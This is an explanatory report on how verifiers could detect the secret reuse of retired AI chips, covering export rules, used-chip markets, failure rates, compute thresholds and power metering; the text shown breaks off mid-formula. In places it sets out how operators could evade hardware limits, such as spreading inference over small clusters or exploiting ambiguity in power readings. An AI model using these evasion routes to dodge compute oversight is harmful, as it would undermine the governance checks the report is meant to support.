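# Detecting the secret reuse of retired AI hardware: power monitoring, network signals and chip tracking

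## What retired AI hardware is and why its reuse matters

Retired AI hardware consists of chips and servers that an owner has taken out of declared service. Some of it stays switched off in its racks, and the rest is stored, sold, set aside as broken or scheduled for destruction. A retired chip may still work, since an owner may retire it because a newer model does the same job with less electricity or because a rule requires it. Reactivation means using this hardware for computing again, and it is unauthorised when a rule, a licence or the owner forbids it.

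An AI accelerator, or AI chip, such as Nvidia's A100, H100 or H200, is a processor built for the arithmetic that AI models require. A server is a computer that houses these chips, often eight of them, and a data centre is a building that supplies many servers with power, cooling and network connections. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, by running large amounts of data through it. Inference runs the trained model to produce answers. Both use compute, which can mean either the capacity to calculate or the amount of calculation performed.

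A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A job's size is the number of FLOP it requires, and a machine's speed is the number it can perform per second (FLOP/s). Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) rate one H100 chip at 989 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They express other hardware in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same capacity. By their calculation, 16 H100s running in a faster 8-bit format at half their peak speed need 7.3 days to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. Because the total depends on running time as well as speed, a slow old chip can still contribute to a large job if it runs for long enough.

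### What "decommissioned" can cover

"Retired" can describe a chip in at least six physical conditions. A chip may sit idle in its rack, still powered and connected, and a command over the network can put it back to work almost at once. If it is switched off in place, somebody has to restore the power. A chip in storage also needs a rack, cooling and a network connection, so returning it to use takes longer and leaves more signs to detect. A resold chip has a new owner and is usually in a different building. A chip described as broken may still work, because a server with a dead power supply can hold eight sound chips. Scher and colleagues would therefore treat broken and surplus chips as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction. Proof that a particular chip was destroyed rules out its reuse.

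For monitoring purposes the physical condition matters less than what an outside checker knows about the chip's whereabouts. That reduces the six conditions to three cases:

- Chips installed at a known site and declared idle or off. The checker knows the building and can put instruments in it. What remains uncertain is whether the chips are working.
- Chips declared to be in storage. There is an address and a count, and the chips should be drawing no power at all, so the check is whether every one of them is still there.
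- Chips nobody has accounted for. These include chips sold on without a record, chips destroyed only on paper, and chips that never entered a register. There is no address to visit.

A broken chip counts as installed or stored, depending on where it is. A resold chip becomes unaccounted for unless the buyer declares it. Hardware can also change category quickly, for example when a single lorry carries it out of a declared warehouse.

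Public figures on unaccounted-for chips cover the whole stock, not just retired chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study from the Existential Risk Observatory, uses data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder too, leaving roughly a million chips without a known owner. Less is known about where the chips are. Epoch has searched only for large sites, and the facilities it has identified house only 15% of the chips.

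### Operator and verifier

The operator controls the hardware and declares what it is doing. The verifier checks those declarations. Terms vary. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a conference paper on recording a cluster's data traffic, calls the operator the "Prover", while Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, refer to an external auditor. Kimpson and colleagues also assume an adversary who actively tries to subvert the audit. Most of the technical difficulty comes from that assumption, because an honest operator's own records would settle most questions about idle machines.

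Who the verifier is depends on the rule. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, it would be an international technical body, and the United States and China would each run their own checks as well. Under an export licence, it is the licensing authority, which relies on records that sellers collect from their customers. Inside a company, it may be the security team.

The operator can also be hard to identify. In a colocation centre, a landlord supplies the building and the power, and tenants bring their own servers. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research quoted in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), says colocation firms may know little about who ultimately uses the computing capacity. Such a landlord could see a dormant row of servers start to draw power without knowing what they were computing or for whom.

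### Who might reactivate hardware, and which rule they would break

A state might secretly reuse retired AI hardware in breach of an international agreement limiting AI development. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), explains why such an agreement would need checks. A state that holds back while a rival carries on could end up at a strategic disadvantage, so it may refuse to hold back unless it can see that the rival is doing the same. A state could cheat by training a forbidden model on chips it had declared switched off. It could also gather retired chips in an undeclared building, which the draft by Scher and colleagues would prohibit for any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents.

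No agreement of this kind is in force. Scher and colleagues write that the political will for their proposed agreement does not yet exist. The other schemes Koopmanschap and Barten compare are also proposals or studies of possible mechanisms.

Firms, by contrast, already face binding rules. The most relevant is a US export regulation that took effect on 19 November 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) says the regulation is meant to stop buyers from getting round limits on chip shipments by renting the same chips remotely in third countries. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that covered chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies with headquarters or an ultimate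 parent in China, Macau or another country on a US restricted list (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores 15,824 on the definition that Scher and colleagues use, so the threshold is about 760 H100s.

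The rule can also apply long after delivery. National Law Review explains that chips already installed abroad may need a new authorisation if the use of their computing capacity changes. For example, a Malaysian operator that shut down a cluster of 1,000 H100s and later restarted it for a Chinese customer would need a licence, even though it had imported nothing. Restarting the cluster for a local hospital would not trigger the same requirement. To prove a violation of this rule, an investigator would therefore have to show that the chips were reactivated and identify the customer.

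Data centres with existing customers of this kind have 90 days, until about mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The same regulation repealed the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, including its scheme for approving foreign data centres (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

Other measures are not yet in force. Reuters' *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) covers a planned domestic law. Malaysia already controls the export and transit of high-performance AI chips of US origin. According to The Straits Times, the new requirements would make data centres disclose, among other things, their electricity consumption and the number of chips they import, though only for chips that fall under US export controls. The government expects to put a data centre bill to Parliament in 2027. Together, those two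 figures would be informative about retired hardware, because a site with many imported chips and low electricity use has chips that are either idle or gone, though it would take an inspection to tell which.

In the United States, the Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. It was still a bill in early December 2026, but Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence package, which normally passes. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims legal expertise, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. That version covers chips "exported, reexported, or in-country transferred", which seems to include second-hand sales inside a foreign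 country. It gives the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement.

The secret user may also be an employee who runs private jobs on machines that the company believes are off, or an outsider who has broken into them. Either one breaks the owner's rules and, in most countries, the criminal law on unauthorised computer access. In these cases, an honest operator may make a false declaration without knowing it. Such an operator has good reason to want an alarm on its idle racks, and will probably accept instruments that a cheating state would resist.

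### Why rules fasten on hardware

Hardware is a proxy for model capabilities, which are what regulators care about. Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit training by the capabilities of the resulting model, but nobody can confidently predict those before training it, whereas compute can be measured in advance. The chips are also expensive and specialised, frontier developers need thousands of them, and very few firms can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten list the bottlenecks: TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three companies produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. Because the chips come from so few factories, a verifier can count them more easily than copies of an algorithm.

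A known weakness of the approach is that a given result takes less and less hardware. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a job that now takes 900 chips would take 100 in two years. A stockpile of retired chips too small to matter today could come to matter without anybody adding to it, at least until the chips began to fail. Scher and colleagues would slow this trend by restricting AI research, a measure they acknowledge is controversial.

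Scher and colleagues argue that old chips matter even if new production soon dwarfs them, because the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips and not on their share of the world's total. This seems right if the rule is an absolute limit, since a cluster big enough for a prohibited training run remains so no matter how many chips others own. The argument is weaker where the concern is which country is ahead, because an ageing cluster matters less as rivals buy newer ones.

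### Three tasks, and where reactivation defeats them

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcing a hardware-based agreement into three tasks. Keeping monitored chips compliant succeeds when no monitored facility violates the agreement. Tracking new chips succeeds when all newly made chips above the agreement's threshold end up in monitored facilities. Finding hidden capacity, meaning unmonitored chips able to break a rule, succeeds when the verifier has located all such existing chips and brought them under monitoring. They expect the search for hidden capacity to fail first as facilities get smaller, and they find that existing proposals concentrate on chips already under monitoring.

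Baker and colleagues similarly distinguish between accounting for the use of known data centres and ruling out hidden ones. Achieving one does not achieve the other. The *Fingerprinting* paper, for example, offers evidence about what a known cluster is doing but treats preventing undeclared compute as out of scope.

Chips declared idle or off threaten the task of keeping monitored chips compliant because that task relies on switching chips off as a fallback. Koopmanschap and Barten judge the task solvable largely because, where monitoring leaves doubt, inspectors can have the hardware powered off and verify continuously that it stays off. In the last resort, the whole facility shuts down. Scher and colleagues include the same fallback in their draft, and they expect that chips would need either continuous on-site monitoring or a shutdown until better monitoring technology matures. Such an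 agreement could thus leave large quantities of working hardware switched off. Koopmanschap and Barten find it reassuring that an operator can cut the power to a facility from a single point. But the operator is the party under suspicion and can presumably restore the power from the same point, so the fallback depends on the verifier's ability to detect that.

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if every new chip is tracked, verifiers need to search for hidden capacity only once, when an agreement begins, because no chips can enter unmonitored channels afterwards. That holds only if no chips leak out of the monitored stock. Their scheme includes chips moving into monitored facilities and violations at those facilities, but not chips leaving a monitored facility and going back into hiding, as a retired chip would if someone carried it out of a declared warehouse. Tracking new production would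 not catch this, since the chip was made years earlier, but a serial number recorded at that time may let a verifier notice that the chip is missing.

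## Where retired chips go and what they can still compute

An owner retiring an AI server can move it to lighter work, keep it in reserve, sell it or hand it to a disposal firm. A faulty server may go to a repair workshop or be stripped for parts. Each change of owner makes a chip harder to trace.

Redeployment is common because every server in a large training job has to keep pace with the others, and operators withdraw machines that can't, even if they could still do other work. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), by the South Korean software company Lablup, describes a cluster with 504 Nvidia B200 chips in 63 servers. In late 2025, the operators trained a language model on 60 of the servers and held three as spares. They also barred individual servers from shared jobs, and three machines accounted for more than half of these exclusions over 73 days. At least two of the three had slowed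 down without failing outright. A server like that delays a large job but may be adequate by itself.

Refurbished servers are sold openly outside China. Dell, HPE and Supermicro have refurbishing programmes with prices 30–40% below new and warranties of one to two years, according to *Secondary GPU Markets*, a guide by the data-centre contractor Introl. Introl has a commercial interest in this market, so its figures are only rough. Disposal firms can sell into the same market once they have wiped the storage drives. Nvidia acknowledges that it cannot track second-hand sales of its products, according to Shilov in *Nvidia's AI GPUs are cheaper to rent in China*, so it can give little help in tracing a chip after resale.

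### The trade in used chips

The best-documented demand for old chips is in China, because the United States has barred sales of the A100 and H100 there since 2022. In August 2025, DigiTimes' *China reportedly turning to second-hand Nvidia A100, H100 GPUs after H20 ban* described a surge of second-hand training systems arriving from overseas after China banned Nvidia's H20, a slower chip designed to comply with the US rules. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese firms turn to used Nvidia GPUs following Beijing H20 crackdown* adds that firms were stripping down A100s and H100s and rebuilding them into systems for inference. The account relies on industry sources and gives no figure for the surge.

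Firmer evidence concerns smaller quantities. According to Fortune (2026), US prosecutors told a court that one scheme shipped 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. One contract in C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) covers four A100s for a state-owned research institute, from a supplier that was not an authorised Nvidia distributor. The A100s may have been new or used, but buyers still wanted a model that Nvidia launched in 2020.

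China has also had its own idle hardware. TechRadar's *Data centers in China are dumping rare 48GB Nvidia RTX 4090D GPUs* relays a DigiTimes Asia report that AI data centres were removing these cards from their racks and selling them for 20,000 to 40,000 yuan each. The RTX 4090D is a gaming card for the Chinese market, and these versions had 48 GB of memory for AI work. After a building boom in 2023 and 2024, many centres used less than 20% of their capacity but needed at least 70% to break even.

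Gaming cards can move between desktop computers and servers if their coolers are changed, since densely packed racks need a different airflow. This complicates any rule about "AI chips". Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer cards from their analysis, whereas Scher and colleagues propose a definition that can include hardware repurposed for AI.

The surplus seems to have ended. Citing the Financial Times, Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* reports that an A100 server cost about 200,000 yuan in late 2025 and as much as 600,000 yuan in 2026. US investigators had tightened enforcement, Taiwan and Malaysia had opened smuggling inquiries, and Chinese customs was blocking the H200s that Washington had approved. Buyers were also modifying more gaming cards to run inference. Rental prices rose too. Shilov had earlier found eight A100s for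 $6 an hour in China, less than in the United States, but by 2026 Chinese rates matched or exceeded American ones.

These prices come from anonymous traders, and Il Sole 24 Ore's *In China, Nvidia chips are selling at record prices* relies on the same Financial Times report. A Reuters story carried by The Standard provides some independent support, citing industry sources who say the price of Nvidia's newest servers nearly doubled for the same reason. If the figures are roughly right, an owner who wrote off an A100 server in 2025 had good reason to take it out of storage and sell it a year later.

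### Repair and parts

Broken chips also have a market. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small Chinese firms were repairing advanced Nvidia chips, mostly H100s and A100s (*In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms*, BNN Bloomberg, 2025). One Shenzhen firm repaired up to 500 chips a month and charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan for each. Another could repair 200 a month and charged about 10% of a chip's original price. An Nvidia spokesperson called the use of restricted products without approved support "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". The volume of repairs is evidence against that claim, but it does not prove that repairs can keep a very large cluster running.

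Most faults are repairable. According to Tom's Hardware, workshops can replace fans and probably small electrical components, mend damaged pins and resolder the processor. The relatively rare exceptions are a cracked processor and a separation of the layer that joins the processor to its memory. A chip beyond repair can still supply parts for others. If technicians move a processor to a different circuit board, a serial number printed on the board will no longer identify the processor.

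Repair workshops also complicate monitoring. The larger Shenzhen firm has a test room that imitates its customers' data centres and holds up to 256 servers, or 2,048 chips at eight per server. A verifier who found the room running at full load would have to decide whether the firm was testing the chips or using them.

### Worn out or merely out of date

A retired chip's remaining useful life depends on whether it had begun to fail or was merely out of date. Repairers told Reuters that a chip generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair, depending on use and maintenance. Measured failure rates vary more widely, partly because some studies count every error, including those that a restart clears, while others count only faults that stop a chip from working.

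*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 855 days of operation of Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. It records 63,253 errors on 848 chips of the A100's generation. More than half were severe memory errors. These came from four chips, and one chip produced 99% of them. Servers were available 99.5% of the time. Most of the serious memory faults appeared during initial testing, so a chip that has already run for a year or two may be past the riskiest part of its early life.

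The longest record comes from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that ran from 2012 to 2019. *SSH-Net* (2026), a statistical study of Titan's failures, covers 19,319 chips. Of these, 1,127 first failed by losing their connection to the server and 3,093 by developing memory errors the hardware could not correct. About 78% had neither failure while under observation.

*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, gives a much more pessimistic figure for Titan: an average life of 2.8 years, or a failure rate of about 30% a year. At that rate, fewer than one chip in five would last six years. The difference may arise because 2.8 years is the average age of the chips that failed, which leaves out the survivors. Some chips were also observed for less than the full period. *Modeling Spatially Correlated Failure-time Data Under Two Distance Functions* (2025) reports that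 the older batch of Titan's chips had many more recorded failures than the newer one, so the average reflects batch quality as well as ordinary wear.

Large training runs provide more recent figures. Lablup recorded 17 failures in 55 days on its 504 chips, and cites 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when Meta trained Llama 3 on up to 16,384 H100s. That works out to one event per chip every 4.5 years at Lablup and every 5.8 years at Meta. Many of these events did no lasting damage. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware faults, cites higher failure rates at IBM, of 2–5% a month, with many cases needing repair by the vendor.

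Newer chips are not necessarily more reliable. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper on network faults, cites a finding that the H100 runs for less than a third as long between memory errors as the A100. All of these measurements come from machines in use, so they are a poor guide to how well a chip works after years in storage.

The age at which Western firms write off chips is a poor guide to how long those chips will stay useful to somebody else. Meta assumes a useful life of 5.5 years for most servers and network equipment, but IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, cautions that such accounting schedules do not estimate how long a chip will physically last. A firm that can buy H100s may retire its A100s because they take up the same rack space and do less than a third of the work, but a buyer who cannot get H100s has no such reason to discard A100s.

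### What reactivation requires

Besides working chips, an operator needs at least six other things to reuse retired hardware, each of which tends to leave evidence.

| Requirement | Purpose | Typical trace |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Runs the chips and the rest of the server | Higher metered consumption, or a new electrical connection |
| Cooling | Removes the heat that the servers produce | Warm exhaust, running fans or chillers |
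| Networking | Links servers to each other, to storage and to users | Purchases of switches and cables, data traffic |
| Software | Controls the chips and runs the model | Downloads, licence checks, error logs |
| Spare parts | Replaces failed components | Orders, shipments, repair invoices |
| Staff | Installs, monitors and repairs the machines | Payroll records, site visits, potential witnesses |

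Software is the easiest of these for an old chip. Tom's Hardware describes second-hand Nvidia cards as "plug-and-play" for developers because Nvidia's programming tools have supported them for years. The newest hardware can be more troublesome. Lablup lists persistent compatibility problems in the early months of its B200 cluster.

Networking and staff are harder to supply, at least for training. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) describes two Meta clusters with 24,000 A100s between them. An ordinary network handles storage and scheduling, and a separate high-speed network carries the data that chips exchange during training. Someone who buys scattered second-hand servers has to rebuild the high-speed network. Staff from five organisations monitored Lablup's much smaller cluster, and together they diagnosed a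 storage bottleneck that appeared with 60 servers but not in tests with two to four.

An operator leaves more or fewer of these traces depending on where the chips start. Chips declared idle at a known site already have most of what they need to run, so the main evidence will be a change in power use, heat or network traffic. If the chips are in storage, the operator also has to move them. For chips nobody has accounted for, purchases or repair bills may be the first lead. Repairs look promising to track because owners of restricted chips cannot use Nvidia's warranty service and may depend on a few independent workshops.

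### How much a thousand old chips can compute

The example below is arithmetic, not a measurement. Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. Real jobs run below that peak because chips spend time waiting for data, so the example assumes 40% utilisation, meaning 40% of peak speed. Over 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, one chip performs:

312 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.40 × 7,776,000 s ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP

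About 1,030 such chips would therefore reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, and about 10,300 would reach 10²⁵. Over a year, about 254 chips would be enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The 400 A100s in the smuggling case would reach it in roughly 232 days.

The 1,030 chips would fill 129 eight-chip servers. They would cost about 77 million yuan at the 2026 peak price, if the quoted price is for an eight-chip server. The two Shenzhen firms that spoke to Reuters could in principle repair that many in about six weeks. The number is small compared with the roughly one million AI chips without a known owner.

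Koopmanschap and Barten use Nvidia's datasheet for its H100 server to estimate that each H100 draws about 1 kW. At that rate, the 1,030 A100s would draw about 1 MW and consume some 2,200 MWh over the 90 days. This estimate is on the high side, since an A100 draws less than an H100. Even so, old chips are relatively conspicuous, because the 1,030 A100s have the computing capacity of only 325 H100s but, at 1 kW per chip, would draw about three times as much power.

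### Compute thresholds in proposed agreements

Whether a thousand old chips matter depends on the limit a rule sets. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that four set numerical thresholds. The four are the draft by Scher and colleagues, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The table shows how many A100s, running for 90 days at 40% utilisation, it would take to reach each of their training limits.

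| Proposal | Monitoring or licence above | A100s needed | Ban above | A100s needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² FLOP | about 10 | 10²⁴ FLOP | about 1,030 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | none | – | 10²⁵ FLOP | about 10,300 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | about 10,300 | 10²⁷ FLOP | about 1.03 million |
| Aguirre | 10²⁵ FLOP | about 10,300 | 10²⁷ FLOP | about 1.03 million |

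The highest proposed ban threshold is a thousand times the lowest. Under the two most permissive proposals, crossing the threshold would take about a million A100s, so a secret stock of them would be an implausible way to do it. Under the strictest proposal, the A100s from a single mid-sized data centre would be enough.

Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because capabilities are hard to predict and algorithms improve quickly. They note that two strong models of 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. By the same arithmetic, that would take roughly 4,100 and 5,200 A100s running for 90 days.

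The draft separately bans further training of existing models, with a threshold of 10²³ FLOP. About 103 A100s could reach that threshold in 90 days. Further training may be the more realistic concern with retired hardware, because the operator would start from a finished model and need only a tenth as many chips.

Three of the proposals also limit the speed of a cluster, so that the rule applies before anyone starts a job. Miotti and colleagues would require a licence above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the peak speed of about 320 A100s, and ban clusters starting at 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Aguirre would require a licence above 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or about 3,200 A100s, and ban clusters starting at 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

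Scher and colleagues propose a much lower limit for unmonitored clusters, 16 H100-equivalents, and apply it to memory as well as speed. Measured by speed alone, an operator could own 50 A100s without exceeding it. However, 16 H100s have 1,280 GB of memory in total, the same as 16 A100s of the larger, 80 GB type, so a seventeenth A100 would exceed the limit. For these old chips, the memory test is therefore about three times stricter than the speed test.

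A cluster of 16 A100s would therefore be legal without monitoring. At 40% utilisation, it would need 58 days to reach 10²² FLOP, the point at which a training run requires approval, and almost 16 years to reach 10²⁴. To reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, an operator would have to combine about 65 such clusters. The draft counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, have fast links or work together on a job, so the combined clusters would count as one. Scher and colleagues say the memory limit is also meant to prevent this kind of distributed training.

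### What comes off the estimate

The figure of 1,030 chips is right only if every chip works for the full 90 days and the job divides neatly among them, and neither is likely with second-hand hardware.

Memory is one constraint on training with retired chips, which have to hold a model's parameters, intermediate results and the next updates to those parameters. An A100 has 40 or 80 GB of memory and a B200 has 192 GB, so a model that fills the memory of a given number of B200s needs at least 2.4 times as many A100s. Splitting the model into more pieces also makes the chips spend more time exchanging results.

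The links that carry those exchanges, called the interconnect, also limit speed. When engineers expanded training on the B200 cluster from 16 servers to 60, processing fell 22%, from 5,500 to 4,267 tokens (fragments of text) per second, presumably per chip. They had to retune the system to recover the lost speed, even with a purpose-built high-speed network. Resold servers connected with whatever cables and switches the operator could find would probably do worse.

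Uneven hardware reduces performance further because a job runs only as fast as its slowest server. Lablup cites research on large clusters in which 59% of jobs using 512 to 1,024 chips encountered components that had slowed down without failing, and finished about 35% late on average. Chips with different histories of use and repair seem especially likely to cause this problem.

Components also fail outright. Kokolis and colleagues found that a single failure can leave thousands of chips idle, because a training job stops when any part of it does. The operator then restarts from the last saved copy of the model. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* puts the time spent saving these copies at 12–43% of training time.

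The closest precedent for the 1,030-chip example is Meta's OPT-175B, a language model trained on 992 A100s. The run needed more than 105 restarts, about one every 14 hours. According to *ReviveMoE*, dealing with failures took 56% of the training time. If the example suffered the same loss, the operator would need about 2,340 chips to finish in 90 days, or about 205 days to finish with 1,030. Cui and colleagues give a more favourable estimate, that a large system needs 5–20% spare capacity to absorb failures. That would raise the total to between 1,080 and 1,240 chips.

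The true figure could lie outside this range. These losses overlap, so multiplying them all together would be wrong, and the assumed 40% utilisation may already include some of the time spent on communication. Still, practical difficulties of this size would at most double or triple the number of chips, while the choice of threshold can change it a thousandfold.

### Why inference suits old chips better

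Most of these difficulties shrink or disappear when the operator runs a finished model instead of training one. Each server can answer a user's question without waiting for the others, and if one breaks down, the rest keep working.

If 1% of servers have a hidden fault, a group of 129 has about a 73% chance of containing at least one faulty server. A single faulty server can stall a training job that uses the whole group. For inference, the same fault rate reduces capacity by about 1%. The slow servers that Lablup's operators excluded from training could still run inference.

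Inference also needs less memory, because there are no corrections to store. A model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 140 GB and fits on two 80 GB A100s with a little room to spare. The chips have to read through those parameters to produce each token, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. An A100 can read 2 TB per second, so two of them could read the model about 28 times a second, which limits a single conversation to about 28 tokens per second. That is fast enough for a chatbot, and each read can serve many conversations at once, which helps explain why the Chinese buyers were rebuilding old training systems for inference.

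The training thresholds in the four proposals do not apply to inference. The draft by Scher and colleagues counts only computation that changes a model's parameters, but its limit on cluster size applies whatever the chips are doing. Scher and colleagues accept that this leaves a gap, and write that if someone had already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe, governments would have to control inference too, with more invasive measures. They also see early signs that AI developers can gain capability by using more compute for inference, which would make small clusters more valuable. An operator with a copy of a capable model could run it on many servers of eight A100s, each below every limit in the proposals, provided the servers were in different places and did not work together.

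## What a power meter shows at a site declared idle or off

Every operation on a chip uses electricity, so a power meter can provide evidence that supposedly retired hardware is working. But a chip also uses electricity when idle, so the verifier at a declared site has to work out whether a reading includes power used for hidden work. This is hard for chips the operator has declared idle and much easier for chips it has declared switched off.

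### Where to put the meter

In continuous metering, the verifier installs an off-chip sensor and logs its readings around the clock. Baker and colleagues would also accept readings at random times, or periodic readings too frequent for the operator to wind work down before each one. A continuous log seems simpler for hardware that should do nothing for months, since any gap in it is a reason to inspect.

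The verifier can meter the whole site, each rack or server, or each chip.

| Level | Equipment | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Site | A few standard meters on the incoming supply | A few busy chips among many idle ones; electricity generated or stored on site |
| Rack or server | A meter on each power distribution unit, the device that feeds the servers | Which chip in a server is working; servers on a different feed |
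| Chip | A sensor between each chip and its power supply | Any chip without a sensor |

Chip-level metering gives the smallest error but is the hardest to install. Baker and colleagues expect that it may require changing the server's design, repeated for thousands of chips. A meter further from the chip is cheaper but also measures the power used by processors, network switches and cooling, which the verifier has to estimate and subtract. These other loads are large. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (Lei, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that AI chips account for about 60% of the power in a server with several of them and about 41% in an AI cluster as a whole.

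Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, expect that meters fitted to existing buildings will usually sit at the rack or the site's incoming supply and take about ten readings a second. Power supplies and other equipment between the chips and the meter smooth out rapid changes in draw, and the meter's own averaging smooths them further. This makes it considerably harder to recognise training by its regular rhythm, but affects measurements of total energy much less, because smoothing shifts energy slightly in time without removing it. Even a slow meter can therefore show that a site used more electricity this month than last.

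### How much an idle chip draws

A chip's idle power draw varies with the software on it. Vadari (2026), in *The Model Parking Tax*, measured an A100 at zero utilisation. It drew 53.7 W with no program attached and 80.0 W once a program had opened a "CUDA context", the session that Nvidia's software needs before it can run anything. An H100 drew 71.8 W and 121.7 W in the same two states. Opening the session raised the A100's clock from 210 to 1,410 MHz, where it stayed even though the program was doing nothing.

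The amount of data in a chip's memory had almost no effect on its power draw. Filling most of the memory changed the draw by less than 1 W on every chip Vadari tested, and unloading a real language model changed it by less than 0.5 W. A power meter therefore cannot distinguish a chip with an empty session from one with a model loaded and ready to answer questions.

Two chips of the same model can also draw different amounts of power when idle. A second A100 in Vadari's tests drew about 105 W with a session open, 25 W more than the first. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) describes idle tests on Kestrel, a supercomputer with H100 servers, in which chips in the same server each had a different average power draw. The verifier would therefore need a baseline for each chip or server, measured when it was sure nothing was running.

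Honest operators will have chips that draw two or three times their minimum power while doing no useful work, so a high idle reading is not suspicious in itself. Lei and colleagues monitored 756 chips of six types in a university cluster for 31 days. In jobs lasting at least two hours, the chips spent 15% of their time with a program loaded and almost no activity. One L40S, a smaller data-centre chip, drew about 110 W in this state and about 35 W after the program ended. A declaration that chips are idle therefore needs to specify whether programs may stay loaded on them.

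### Turning watts into operations

In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues describe a chip's power draw with a simple formula:

P = rF + P₀

- P is the power draw in watts, which is what the meter measures.
- F is the number of operations the chip performs per second.
- r is the energy that each operation costs, in joules. Kimpson and colleagues call it the exchange rate.
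- P₀ is the overhead, or the power that does not go into operations, such as leakage inside the chip, idle circuits and cooling.

If the verifier knew r and P₀, it could calculate F. Suppose a chip draws 300 W, its overhead is 80 W and each operation uses 2 picojoules (pJ, trillionths of a joule). The remaining 220 W would correspond to 110 trillion operations per second.

In practice, the operator controls both r and P₀, and an outside meter measures neither. The cost of an operation depends on how many tiny circuits inside the chip have to switch and on the voltage at which they do it:

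r = α × (C/N) × V²

Here α is the share of the circuitry that switches in each clock cycle, C is the circuitry's total capacitance, N is the number of operations completed per cycle, and V is the voltage. Clock speed does not appear in the formula, because at a given voltage a faster clock raises power and the rate of operations in the same proportion.

Kimpson and colleagues ran the same matrix multiplication in 60 variations on an A100 and measured how much its energy use changed. The number format had the largest effect. With everything else fixed, the format that used the most energy used 13.5 times as much as the one that used the least. The values of the numbers being multiplied could change energy use by a factor of 1.88, because a circuit that keeps receiving zeros hardly switches. The location of the data in memory changed it by only 4%, though the effect could be much larger for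 work that depends heavily on memory. They could not vary the voltage, so they assumed it could change energy use by a factor of about 1.5.

Across all 60 variations, the chip's total energy use ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 pJ per operation. A reading of 3,000 joules could therefore mean 154 trillion operations at 19.5 pJ each or about 3,800 trillion at 0.786 pJ each. Improving the meter would not narrow this range, because the reading is the same in both cases.

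Baker and colleagues write that there is no simple way to deduce a chip's rate of computation from physical measurements. They suggest that a verifier may only be able to list possibilities, such as one number of operations if the chip was training a model and another if it was running one. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also expect that classifying a chip's activity from power readings would be difficult if a state were trying to disguise it.

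### The largest amount of work a reading could hide

Since a reading cannot give the amount of computation, Kimpson and colleagues calculate the largest amount of hidden work that it fails to exclude. They assume that nobody has tampered with the meter, that it is perfectly accurate, and that the declared work really ran. Call the number of declared operations D and the number of hidden operations H. The total energy over the monitoring period is then:

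E = r_D × D + r_H × H + E₀

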